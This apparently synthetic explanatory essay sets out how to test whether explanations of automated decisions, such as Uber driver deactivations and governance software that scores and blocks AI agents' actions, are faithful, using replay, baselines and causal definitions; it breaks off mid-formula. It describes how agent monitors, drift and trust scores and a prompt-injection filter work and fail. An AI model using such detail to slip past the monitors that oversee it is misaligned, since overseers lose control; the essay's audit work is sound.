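# How to test whether explanations of automated governance decisions are faithful to what drove them

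## Automated governance decisions and the explanations given for them

An automated governance decision is a decision by software to allow, limit or refuse something to a person, an account or an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own). Banks use such software to decide on loan applications, ride-hailing platforms use it on drivers' accounts, and companies that run AI agents use it on the steps those agents try to take. Many of these decisions come with a written explanation that cites data about past behaviour. That data can be accurate and still have had no effect on the outcome, so anyone judging the explanation needs a way to tell whether the data affected the decision.

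Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software switched off the accounts of drivers in Europe when it suspected fraud or found that their customer ratings were too low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Suspected fraud led to a temporary block, and ratings that stayed low led to a permanent one. The Dutch regulator found no human intervention, according to the French authority CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber is appealing against the fine of nearly €825 million and maintains that people did review permanent deactivations, in a reply quoted in TechRadar's *'A computer should not make decisions on its own'* (2026). Drivers got little explanation. Some received a notice that they had broken Uber's terms by committing fraud, according to a court summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Others lost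 their accounts over "irregular trips" and were told nothing further, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

An imaginary case replaces the driver with an AI agent that looks after customer records. Of its 847 actions so far, 72 per cent have been reads, 21 per cent writes and 7 per cent queries. Then it begins to write far more than it reads. When it next tries to change a record, its governance software refuses, with the message that the agent's behaviour has drifted. Drift is how far a person's or agent's recent behaviour differs from their earlier pattern. The figures for the agent's earlier actions come from *Behavioral Fingerprints*, part of the documentation for Nomotic, an open-source program that scores each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out.

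### How logs become scores

Ratings, fraud flags and drift scores are behavioural signals, which are measures computed from a log of each trip or action by a person or an agent. Some are simple ratios. For example, a driver who accepts 50 trips and cancels 9 has a cancellation rate of 18 per cent. Others involve a good deal of interpretation even before they are used in a decision. Uber's systems reportedly flagged drivers for accepting trips that they did not intend to complete. Logs don't record intentions, so the software must have inferred them from other data. According to WageIndicator's summary of the case, Ola, another ride-hailing platform, used a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", and its drivers went to court to see both.

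Drift needs more arithmetic. Nomotic compares the agent's earlier mix of actions with its recent mix by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. Write p for an action's share of the earlier mix, q for its share of the recent one, and m for the average of p and q. The divergence is then

½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where the sums run over all types of action. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. Suppose the agent goes from 72, 21 and 7 per cent to 30 per cent reads, 63 per cent writes and 7 per cent queries. The formula gives 0.14. By the default bands in Nomotic's *Bidirectional Drift Detection*, anything up to 0.2 is low and only goes into the log, while 0.6 or more suspends the agent. To get that far the agent would have to do something drastic, such as devoting 70 per cent of its actions to deletions it had never made before, with 25 per cent writes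 and 5 per cent reads (0.64).

By this measure, an agent that has tripled its share of writes has hardly drifted. But operators can also set other limits. The examples in Nomotic's *Behavioral Invariants* include a cap of 0.20 on drift in actions and one of 0.3 on the ratio of writes to reads. The agent's ratio has gone from 0.29 to 2.1, so with both caps in force, only the ratio rule would stop it. Nomotic can also give some kinds of drift extra weight, which the example leaves out. A message that attributed the stop to drift would name the wrong rule but still sound right, because the agent had drifted in the everyday sense of the word.

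Signals also affect one another. Under the defaults in Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust*, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.5, gains 0.01 for each completed action and loses 0.05 for each refusal or serious drift alert. Twenty completed actions raise the score to 0.70, and two refusals and one such alert then lower it to 0.55. A declining score makes borderline decisions more likely to be referred to a human, even when the score is still fairly high. One refusal can therefore affect much later rulings, and the explanation "trust was declining" may be true but omit what started the decline.

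Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for a similar toolkit, describes a score from 0 to 1,000 with five weighted components, including policy compliance (weight 0.25) and output quality (0.20). Each component is a moving average in which the newest event counts for a tenth, so seven failed tasks in a row roughly halve the output-quality component. One sample rule denies write operations to any agent with a score below 700, so an agent at 650 is denied regardless of what it tried to write.

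Governance systems base decisions on numbers like these mainly because a single action reveals so little. Writing to a customer record is routine for one agent and alarming for another, and one cancelled trip means nothing. Permissions set what an agent may do in general, but they don't detect a slow change across hundreds of permitted actions. Many executives also want automatic control. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, and 80.2 per cent rated safeguards that block agents in breach of policy as critical or highly critical. For audit trails that trace an agent's logic and sources, the figure was 76.1 per cent. Scores may soon be shared between organisations as well. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft from an author at Nomotic that has no standing as a standard, specifies a trust score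 that accompanies an agent's identity. An operator could then have to explain a refusal based on a number that somebody else computed.

### Where the reasons come from

The most direct source of an explanation is the decision procedure itself. When Microsoft's toolkit quarantines an agent after a run of failures, the component that applies the limit also supplies the reason: "Consecutive failure threshold breached (21 >= 20)". A decision record gives a fuller explanation by storing the inputs, rule or model version, intermediate results and outcome of one decision. Nomotic's *BehaviorLedger* describes a record that includes the input and output of every step and marks the step that settled the verdict. The software collects this information as it decides, and can later print it as several paragraphs of prose for a compliance review.

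A complex statistical model may combine hundreds of inputs and seldom has an identifiable step that compares, for example, a cancellation rate with a limit, so developers attach a second program that probes the model from outside. This program produces a post hoc explanation, which is one generated after the decision by a process separate from the decision procedure. The explanation may be a feature attribution, in which a method such as SHAP or LIME gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. It may also be a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to come out otherwise ("with a cancellation rate under 12 per cent you would have kept your account").

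Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out the irony of responding to one opaque system by adding another technical layer. In one of their credit-scoring examples, the explanation cites employment stability, which the model does not use. In another, the lender truthfully tells a woman that a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan would together have brought approval, but deliberately withholds another counterfactual, that she would have got the loan if she were a man.

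Agent governance software also produces post hoc explanations. After a drift alert, the analyser in Nomotic's *Drift Causal Analysis* looks for likely causes, including configuration changes in the preceding hour, and attaches what the documentation calls a diagnostic narrative. The sample text attributes drift in seven finance agents to a model update, with a confidence of 0.85. The same page lists 0.85 as the typical confidence for model updates in general, so the figure adds little information about these seven agents. The narrative also explains why the agents' behaviour changed, not why the software refused an action.

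Language models increasingly write these explanations. An operator gives the model the decision record or the attribution scores and asks for a paragraph, which can be written for an auditor, an engineer or the person affected. In *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025) warn that such texts tend towards what people find reasonable and may misrepresent the underlying model. If the language model also made the decision, its account is a self-explanation. In practice, records and self-explanations can be hard to separate. The specialists whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed often valued "decision traces" above ordinary logs because a trace contains the steps between input and output, but part of what they meant by a trace was the model's own written reasoning.

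### Lists and narratives

The same feature attribution can be presented as a list or as a narrative. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) shows both for one loan application. The applicant is 22 and wants 3,632 euros, and the attribution consists of five numbers: +0.13 for the amount, −0.12 for age, −0.04 for renting, and −0.03 each for the purpose (a car) and for sex (female). A descriptive explanation turns these into sentences in order of size. A narrative explanation is a connected text that presents the decision as the result of stated causes. In the sample narrative, the model starts with the amount, which pushes towards bad credit risk. The applicant's age then counterbalances the amount, her renting reduces the concern, and in the end the favourable factors (0.22 in total) outweigh the amount.

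Cedro and Martens identify four properties that make a text a narrative: continuous structure, cause and effect, fluent language and varied vocabulary. One of their tests for continuity calculates how much a text's perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts its words, rises when its sentences are shuffled. If perplexity rises from 20 to 26, the text scores (26 − 20)/20 = 0.3. The score should be near zero for a list and higher for a story.

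They prefer narratives because people reason and understand through them, which seems fair. But the writer of the narrative added a sequence that the five attribution scores don't support. The scores have no order in time, so they give no reason to think the model used the amount first and then age. The caption above the example also gives the prediction as high credit risk, while both sample texts explain a prediction of good credit risk. This mismatch doesn't make the narrative read any worse, and a continuity score could not detect it because its only input is the text.

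### Faithful, plausible, grounded

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that drove the decision. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. It is grounded if its factual statements match recorded data.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about models that process language, is the usual reference for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg did not invent the distinction, and they trace this use of "faithful" to 1985. They objected that researchers conflated the two, often without saying which one they had measured. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that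 judge.

Testing whether people work better with an explanation does not show that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their results would improve, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by reading an explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They doubt that any explanation of a complex model is completely faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful it is and for which cases. This graded approach suits governance decisions, where an explanation may well name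 two factors that mattered and a third that did not.

Groundedness needs its own term because explanations from behavioural data contain many figures, and a reader who finds the figures correct is likely to check no further. For example, a driver might be told, "We suspended your account because you cancelled 18 per cent of your trips."

Suppose the log does show 9 cancellations in 50 trips, but a low rating triggered the suspension, and the driver doesn't believe the message because colleagues who cancel far more are still on the road. The message is then grounded, but neither faithful nor plausible. If the log instead shows 4 cancellations in 50 trips, and the driver has a poor memory and a friend who lost an account over cancellations, the message is only plausible. A message can also be only faithful, though this is unusual. For example, the cancellation rule might suspend the account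 at a rate of 26 per cent, but a faulty template prints 18. The message then gives the right reason with the wrong figure, and the driver, who knows that the published limit is 20 per cent, takes it for a pretext.

An explanation does the most damage when it is grounded and plausible but did not drive the decision. Suppose a driver is told that their account was deactivated for cancelling too many trips, when a rating rule alone caused the deactivation. The driver finds the reason fair, checks the cancellation figure, and stops cancelling trips, but loses the account again a month later because of the rating rule.

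### From behaviour to reader

An automated system records a driver's behaviour as a signal and uses that signal to make a decision. It then produces explanation data about the decision, such as a decision record or a set of attribution scores, and turns them into a text for the driver to read. Any of these steps, including the driver's reading of the text, can go wrong while the others work, and each kind of failure requires a different check.

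Some of the checks depend on replay, or running the decision procedure again on the recorded inputs, either unchanged or with chosen changes. To test whether the cancellation rate caused the suspension, an auditor sets it to a baseline value that represents the signal's absence, such as the city average, and leaves everything else unchanged. If the replay no longer produces a suspension, the rate was a but-for cause, meaning that without it the decision would have been different, other things being equal.

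| Link | How it can break | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to signal | The platform counts riders' cancellations as the driver's, or computes the rate only after the suspension | Compare the cited value with the log and with the record from the moment of decision |
| Signal to decision | The rate was high, but a low rating triggered the suspension | Replay the decision with the rate at its baseline |
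| Decision to explanation data | An attribution method ranks the rate first although the procedure ignored it | Compare the ranking with the results of replay |
| Explanation data to text | The writer alters a figure or adds a cause | Compare each statement with the data behind it |
| Text to reader | The driver draws the wrong lesson, or a reviewer approves without looking further | Measure what readers understand and do |

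Researchers do not always use "faithful" for the same link. Cedro and Martens describe an existing framework that compares generated texts with the attribution scores behind them, and they count this as a check of faithfulness. In the table, this check belongs to the link from explanation data to text. If the scores misrepresent the model, a paragraph can reproduce every score correctly and still give the driver the wrong reason. A self-explanation may have no scores to compare, because the text comes straight from the model that made the decision.

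## Deciding what counts as a cause of the decision

A faithful explanation gives the reasons that drove the decision, but "drove" is too vague to test. Someone who says that cancellations drove a driver's suspension might mean that the driver would have kept the account without them, that they were enough to cause the suspension, or that they explain why this driver was suspended and a colleague was not. One of these claims can be true and another false, even when nobody disputes the data or the rule.

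An invented rule makes this easier to see. A ride-hailing platform calculates

score = 0.5 × cancellations + 0.3 × location mismatch + 0.2 × complaints

and suspends every driver who reaches 0.6. All three signals run from 0 to 1. Location mismatch measures how often a driver's phone was somewhere other than where the trip log puts it. One driver has 0.9 for cancellations, 0.8 for mismatch and 0.3 for complaints. The score is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.75, so the platform suspends the account.

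### But-for causes

The idea of a but-for cause goes back at least to David Hume, whose 1748 definition of a cause included the condition that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) quotes this line. Lawyers apply the same idea as the but-for test, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) defines it exactly. A factor's having the value x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and some other value x′ would have prevented the outcome.

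The change from x to x′ has to be what philosophers call an intervention, meaning a change that can affect the outcome only through the factor in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which sets out James Woodward's version of this idea, illustrates it with a barometer. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, so moving the needle by hand does not cause a storm. Similarly, suspended drivers might work more nights than other drivers even though the suspension rule ignores working hours. Unlike the weather, software is easy to intervene on, because an assessor can use replay.

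Setting cancellations to zero lowers the driver's score to 0.30, and setting mismatch to zero lowers it to 0.51. Neither score brings a suspension, so cancellations and mismatch are both but-for causes. Setting complaints to zero lowers the score only to 0.69, which still brings a suspension, so complaints are not a but-for cause, although they added 0.06 to the score.

This kind of replay holds the other signals fixed, but outside the software they may change too. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) describes a lender that approves a loan when income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 would need an income of just over 100,000 if savings stayed the same. But people with higher incomes also save more, and if savings rise by three tenths of any extra income, just over 85,000 is enough. Holding savings fixed is the right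 way to explain a past decision, because the software used only the recorded values, but advice about what to do next should account for the rise in savings.

### Why no baseline is neutral

Zero was only one possible baseline. An assessor could also use the average for drivers in the same city, say 0.5 for cancellations, 0.4 for mismatch and 0.3 for complaints, or this driver's own figures from the previous quarter, say 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. The table shows the score after resetting one signal at a time.

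| Baseline | Cancellations reset | Mismatch reset | Complaints reset | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.69 | Cancellations and mismatch |
| Peer averages | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.75 | Cancellations |
| Previous quarter | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 | Mismatch |

So "we suspended you because of location mismatch" is faithful by two of the baselines and unfaithful by the other, even though the driver, rule and data are the same. All three answers are correct. One definition of a causal effect in the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry is the difference between the outcomes with the factor at x and at x′, in given circumstances. A question about the effect of a mismatch of 0.8 is therefore incomplete unless it also names x′, the baseline.

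*XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, uses zero as its default baseline because people typically consider it neutral. In the driver rule, though, zero stands for someone who never cancels and never draws a complaint, and there may be no such driver in the city. Peer averages, which look fairer, leave out any fault that everyone shares. If tall buildings disrupt every phone's location signal, the average mismatch rises, and mismatch may stop counting as a cause for anybody while still adding to everybody's score. Comparing the driver with their own past leaves out old habits. Cancellations contribute 0.45 of the 0.75, yet they disappear from the last row because this driver cancelled just as often in the previous quarter.

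The same problem arises with attribution methods. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied one method to one neural network twice, with different baselines, and got different results for which inputs mattered. The paper treats both as correct answers to different questions, and warns that an input may look important merely because its value is far from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite earlier work in which changing from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most scores. The problem extends to Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, and even to some of the tests for ranking attribution methods, according to *Back to the Baseline* (2025).

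*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for the baseline on the decision boundary, where the outcome is about to change. This is attractive for a rule with a threshold, but the boundary contains many points. A driver with 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 scores exactly 0.6, and so does one with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The suspended driver has too many cancellations compared with the first, while the excess is all in mismatch compared with the second.

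Sarpong and Commey seem right to regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only when researchers leave their baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one. For a rule this simple, an assessor can also publish the values at which the decision changes, so that readers can apply whatever baseline they think fair. With the other signals as recorded, the driver would have kept the account if cancellations had been below 0.6 or if mismatch had been below 0.3, but no reduction in complaints would have helped.

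### Suspended rather than what?

Most drivers who ask why a platform suspended them want to know why it didn't just send a warning, or why it didn't suspend a colleague. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls this alternative the foil, and in *Making a Difference* he argues that a good answer cites something that made the difference between what happened and the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. But it doesn't explain why India had one when other countries with the same drought did not. The answer to that question may be that India's government had failed to store food.

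Suppose the platform also warns drivers who score at least 0.5 but less than 0.6. The answer then depends on both the foil and the baseline.

| Question | Zero baseline | Peer averages |
|---|---|---|
| Why suspended rather than warned? | Mismatch (0.51 without it) | Cancellations (0.55) |
| Why suspended rather than left alone? | Cancellations (0.30) | Cancellations and mismatch together (0.43) |

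With a zero baseline, removing cancellations lowers the score so far that the platform takes no action at all, rather than issuing a warning. A platform that answers "why not just a warning?" with "because of your cancellations" has therefore explained why it chose suspension over no action, perhaps without noticing that this is a different question.

The foil could instead be a colleague who has 0.9 for cancellations and 0.3 for complaints, like the suspended driver, but only 0.1 for mismatch, and so scores 0.54 and gets a warning. Both drivers cancel equally often, so mismatch can explain why one was suspended and the other warned, but cancellations can't. Choosing the colleague also sets the baseline for mismatch at 0.1. Lipton points out that a foil of this kind holds fixed everything the two cases have in common, including things the person asking doesn't know about. A driver who has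 never seen the formula can therefore still ask a precise question by pointing to a colleague.

Lipton also explains why a complete account can be less useful than a contrastive one. A full list of the conditions behind a car's black smoke includes many that also keep the engine running, and an owner who removed one of those might only stop the car. The owner needs to know what differs between a smoking car and a normal one. Similarly, a suspended driver who receives all the inputs and weights behind the score may still not know what to change.

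### When two rules give the same result

The platform now adds an identity rule that suspends anyone who fails a photo check, and this driver fails. The score of 0.75 would have led to a suspension even if the driver had passed, and the failed check would have led to one even if the driver had never cancelled a trip. No single factor is now a but-for cause, whichever baseline the assessor uses, although the suspension clearly had a cause. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined.

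Sufficient sets avoid this problem. A set of factors is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the same decision, whatever the other inputs are. The failed check is sufficient alone, and cancellations and mismatch are sufficient together because they bring the score to 0.69 even without complaints. A factor counts as a cause if it belongs to a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient without it. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) describes this as a widespread intuition about causes, and lawyers know it as Richard Wright's NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". By this test, the failed check, cancellations and mismatch are causes, but complaints are not, because every sufficient set that includes them is still sufficient without them.

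The words "whatever the other inputs are" matter. In Beckers's loan example, an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 are enough for approval as long as the applicant's savings build up in the usual way. An applicant who hears only that these two figures are enough might spend 20,000 of the savings, and the lender would then refuse the loan.

Suppose the driver is told only that their score was 0.75 and the limit is 0.6. That message is true, and the score was sufficient for the suspension, but the message is incomplete. The driver might spend three months bringing the score down and then find the account still blocked because of the photo check. The but-for test cannot detect this omission because, under that test, neither the score nor the failed check counts as a cause.

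### Actual causation and its costs

Philosophers and computer scientists use "actual causation" for the question of which particular events caused a particular outcome. They have worked for decades on overdetermined cases, in which either of two events would have been enough on its own. Halpern's example is a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. Under the definitions that he and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and 2005, an assessor may imagine that the match never fell. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the match. Halpern's stricter 2015 definition allows an assessor to hold other factors at their actual values while changing the suspected cause, but not to imagine different values for them. Under this definition, the lightning and the match together form one cause, and each is only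 part of it.

In the driver's case, the modified definition gives two joint causes: the failed check together with cancellations, and the failed check together with mismatch. Changing the failed check to a pass and either cancellations or mismatch to zero would have saved the account. Complaints are not part of either cause, which matches the result of the NESS test.

The definitions disagree even without the identity rule. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition only A is a cause, but under the older ones B can be a cause too, if A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, that would have made B's share decisive. Complaints play the same role as B's share, because if cancellations had been 0.7, the score would have been 0.65 with complaints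 and 0.59 without them. An explanation that lists complaints among the causes is therefore faithful under the 2005 definition but not under the 2015 one.

Halpern finds the right answer for the river unclear, and notes that the aim in law is typically to hold B partly responsible. For decisions about accounts, the stricter definition seems better, because a driver who reads that complaints caused the suspension will try to reduce them, even though fewer complaints would not have prevented it. The platform could still mention that complaints added to the score.

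The order in which software runs its rules can also matter. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Suppose the platform's program checks identity first and stops if a driver fails. The score rule then never runs, just as Billy's rock never hits the bottle. If an assessor keeps the score rule from running and changes the failed check to a pass, the driver is not suspended, which makes the failed check the cause. If the program always runs both rules, the case is like the forest fire. Replays that change only the inputs give the same results for both designs, so an assessor needs the code or a decision record that shows which rules ran.

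One drawback of these accounts is that an answer holds only relative to a model, meaning a chosen list of factors and the equations that connect them. Halpern and Pearl accept this and argue that the debate should be about which model describes the situation better. But some of the effects are odd. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, B's two voters are not causes of A's victory. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, they become causes if the model adds a third candidate who receives no votes. The modified definition avoids that result, but its answers also depend on the choice of factors. If the forest-fire model records whether the fire started from lightning, a match or both, the lightning becomes a full cause instead of part of one. Similarly, if a platform stores a code for "suspended under both rules", an assessor could find that each rule was a full cause of the suspension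 instead of part of one.

Identifying causes can also require a lot of computation. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single factor is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, so no known method is fast in every case. Shortcuts exist for a weighted sum with a threshold, but a model with 30 interacting signals could require testing more than a billion combinations of resets.

The definitions also leave a need for judgement about what is normal. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) adds a theory of defaults, or assumptions about how things usually go, to repair what he calls a serious defect in the Halpern-Pearl approach. Someone has to supply those assumptions, as with the choice of a baseline.

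### Causes further back

The threshold is also a but-for cause. If a manager had set it at 0.8, this driver would still be working. Whatever produced the signals is a cause in the same sense. Suppose developers trained the mismatch software on suburban trips, and it gives high readings to anyone who drives among tall buildings. With better training data, the driver's mismatch reading might have been 0.2 and the score 0.57. "Mismatch caused the suspension" is then a faithful account of how the rule treated its inputs, even though the reading was wrong.

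Halpern and Pearl separate the factors under study from the background. Someone who asks whether lightning or a match caused a fire usually takes the oxygen and the dry wood for granted. Explanations to drivers nearly always treat the rule as background. That is reasonable when a driver wants to know which part of their record counted against them, but much less so when the driver's complaint is about the rule.

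Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly distinguish justifying a model from contesting a decision. Justification concerns the use of a model on everyone, and developers and the organisations that make the decisions must show that the model is reliable. Contesting concerns one person's case, and that person has to find the error. Many errors lie in the model itself. For example, health costs can be a poor proxy for health needs, and a patient would struggle to discover this from an explanation of one decision. The driver with the faulty mismatch reading has the same difficulty, because an explanation that names mismatch identifies the right signal but doesn't reveal that the software behind it is unreliable.

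Suppose the software only recommends suspensions and an employee has to approve each one. A suspension then requires both the recommendation and the approval, so both are but-for causes. The approval is a but-for cause even if the employee approves everything unread, because a refusal would have stopped the suspension. The but-for test therefore can't distinguish real review from a formality.

An assessor learns more by asking what the approval itself depended on. The assessor could give the employee the same file with the opposite recommendation, or a file in which the evidence plainly doesn't support a suspension. If the employee approves whatever the software recommends, the software's reasons are in practice the reasons for the decision. A record of 400 approvals out of 400 doesn't prove this, since all 400 recommendations may have been sound. The employee may also have relied on something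 outside the file, such as a phone call from a passenger. In that case the software's explanation is incomplete, and no replay will show what is missing.

### What to write down before testing

An assessor therefore has to specify the contrast, the baseline and the level of cause before testing an explanation. For the suspended driver, the question might be: "Why did the platform suspend this account rather than send a warning, compared with average drivers in the same city that month, taking the rule, the threshold and the signal readings as given?" Without the identity rule, the answer is cancellations. If the baseline is zero, the answer is mismatch, and if the threshold is also in question, the answer includes whoever set it at 0.6.

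When the identity rule also applies, the assessor should list every set of factors sufficient for the decision and record whether the program ran both rules.

The explanation under test will rarely specify any of this. A driver who reads "because you cancelled too many trips" probably takes "too many" to mean more than other drivers, which suggests peer averages as the baseline. Where the wording leaves real doubt, the assessor can test more than one reading and report each result. Writing the question down first matters because anyone who picks the baseline after seeing the replays can choose whether an explanation that names only mismatch passes or fails.

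## Checking whether the cited signals existed when the decision was made

After writing down the question, an assessor can test an explanation most quickly by checking timing. A value calculated after a decision cannot have influenced it. For each signal the explanation names, the assessor finds out when the software calculated the cited value and whether the decision procedure read it.

Suppose a platform suspends a driver who has cancelled 6 of 50 accepted trips, a rate of 12 per cent. The software then cancels the driver's three remaining bookings and counts them as the driver's own cancellations. An hour later the driver reads, "We suspended you because you cancelled 18 per cent of your trips." Anyone who checks the log will find 9 cancellations in 50 trips, but the rate only reached 18 per cent because of the suspension, so it can't have been the reason for it.

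A signal may have influenced the decision even if the cited figure dates from after it. The suspension program may have acted on the earlier value of 12 per cent, in which case the message cites the right signal but the wrong value. A figure can also exist before a decision without the program ever reading it. For example, a platform might calculate every driver's cancellation rate each night for a management report, while its suspension rule uses only ratings and fraud flags. Even if the program did read a signal, a replay is still needed to test whether that signal affected the decision.

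### What a decision record has to hold

A database that keeps only each driver's current cancellation rate is useless for this check, because the rate will have changed since the decision. The decision record needs to hold:

- the time of the decision, the time when the software calculated each signal, and the period of behaviour that each signal covers
- the value of each signal that the procedure actually read
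- the version of the rule or model, with the weights and thresholds then in force
- the rules that ran, and the step that settled the outcome
- anything carried over from earlier decisions, such as a trust score
- the time when the record itself was written, and who wrote it.

Several recent designs include some of these items. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for clinical AI, stores a timestamp and a hash of the context in which the system decided. A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if the data change. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, a draft that has no standing as a standard, distinguishes when an agent's action finished, when logging software captured it, and when an outside custodian stored it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the policy clauses that produced the decision,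 so an auditor can trace a disputed decision to a particular clause.

Developers can easily leave the most important item out of a decision record. The open-source project *Reckon* examined records from five systems and found that all five looked sufficient but were not. In one system, which used the AI agent toolkit LangGraph, three runs stored the same rationale but had two different outcomes. The threshold that separated them appeared nowhere in the 12,286 bytes the system saved, so an explanation written from those records would have repeated the rationale and missed the threshold. In another, the policy engine OPA gave opposite rulings on identical inputs under the same policy version, and its log did not show why.

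State carried over from earlier decisions can cause a similar problem. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a filter that protects AI agents from malicious instructions. Under its published rule, the filter blocks every request with a score at or above a set threshold. But the records show such blocks only for some of the first 48 requests, and when the same request came in more than once, its outcome depended on its place in the queue. Only the records of individual decisions revealed that the filter was not following its published rule.

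More detailed records help. *Brain API* (2026) tested two kinds of record against six questions an auditor might ask. The researchers could answer all six from a detailed decision record, but only two from an ordinary log of admissions and rejections. Using the detailed record alone, they could also work out which option the system should have selected, and their result matched the actual selection in all 10 cases. However, they chose the questions and built the system, and a match shows only that the recorded scores fit the recorded choice.

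Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, reviewed more than 25 existing formats and found none that covers model outputs, rules, connections between systems and governance information in a single record. Solozobov acknowledges that when a statistical model makes the whole decision, the proposed replacement records the model's inputs and the authority under which it ran, but not how it reached its output. An assessor can still check whether those inputs existed when the decision was made.

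A compulsory field does not guarantee a true entry. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 public statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. In one, the platform's team did not know the date of the content, so it entered the date of the decision in order to upload the statement. Another had the French word for "empty" in the field for the facts behind the decision. A program that checks for blank fields would accept both.

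### Nomotic's sample explanation

Nomotic is a useful case because its developers document both how the software decides on an agent's actions and how it explains those decisions. The analysis below is based on Nomotic's documentation as of March 2026, not on tests of the software.

Nomotic's *Behavioral Provenance* gives a sample explanation that attributes a denial to three things: the agent's write-to-read ratio had been over its contract limit for 15 minutes, the term "research" was shifting towards booking-type actions, and trust was declining. A contract here is a set of limits on an agent's behaviour. The shift in "research" is semantic drift, a change in what the agent does in response to a word in its instructions.

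The same page lists the order in which the software works:

1. Score the action and reach a verdict.
2. Update the agent's trust score.
3. Update the agent's behavioural profile and compute drift.
4. Compare drift with the contract's limits.
5. Assemble a snapshot of the agent's behaviour.
6. Write the audit record, including the snapshot.

According to the page's own list, the software takes the snapshot after the verdict, once it has updated trust and drift and checked the contract. Yet the page presents the snapshot as the agent's state "at the exact moment of every governance decision". Nomotic's other pages give a similar order. The software evaluates contract limits "after every verdict", according to Nomotic's page on them, and then records any breach of a drift threshold in the verdict's metadata, according to *Behavioral Contracts*. A reader who finds the breach stored with the verdict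 could easily assume that the software detected it before reaching the verdict.

Suppose an agent with a steady trust score of 0.50 tries something outside its permissions, and the software refuses. The refusal lowers the score by 0.05, so the snapshot shows 0.45. An explanation based on the snapshot could then cite declining trust, even though the refusal caused the decline, much as the suspension raised the driver's cancellation rate. The same error can occur with drift. The behavioural profile includes the agent's mix of past verdicts, so a refusal can increase the drift figure that appears in the explanation for that refusal.

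The write-to-read ratio is a less clear case. If a breach had lasted 15 minutes and the agent had been active, the software should have detected it after earlier verdicts, so some reading of the ratio would have existed before the denial, but the procedure may not have used it. Nomotic's *The 14 Governance Dimensions* lists everything the software scores before a standard verdict, and the list includes neither the ratio nor the meaning of a word. The imaginary agent that looks after customer records has a ratio of 2.1, far over a cap of 0.3. According to Nomotic's pages, the software would rule on the agent's next write before comparing the new ratio with the cap, and an earlier breach would affect that ruling only if the procedure used it.

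### Could falling trust account for the denial?

Trust is different because the procedure does read it, at the value it had before the verdict. To see how much difference it can make, an assessor needs the formula in Nomotic's *Architecture Overview*. Each dimension gives the action a score s from 0 (greatest concern) to 1 (no concern), and has a weight w and a confidence c. With the default settings, the overall score is

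Σ(s × w × c) / Σ(w × c) + 0.2 × (trust − 0.5) − 0.3 × max(0, 0.2 − lowest s),

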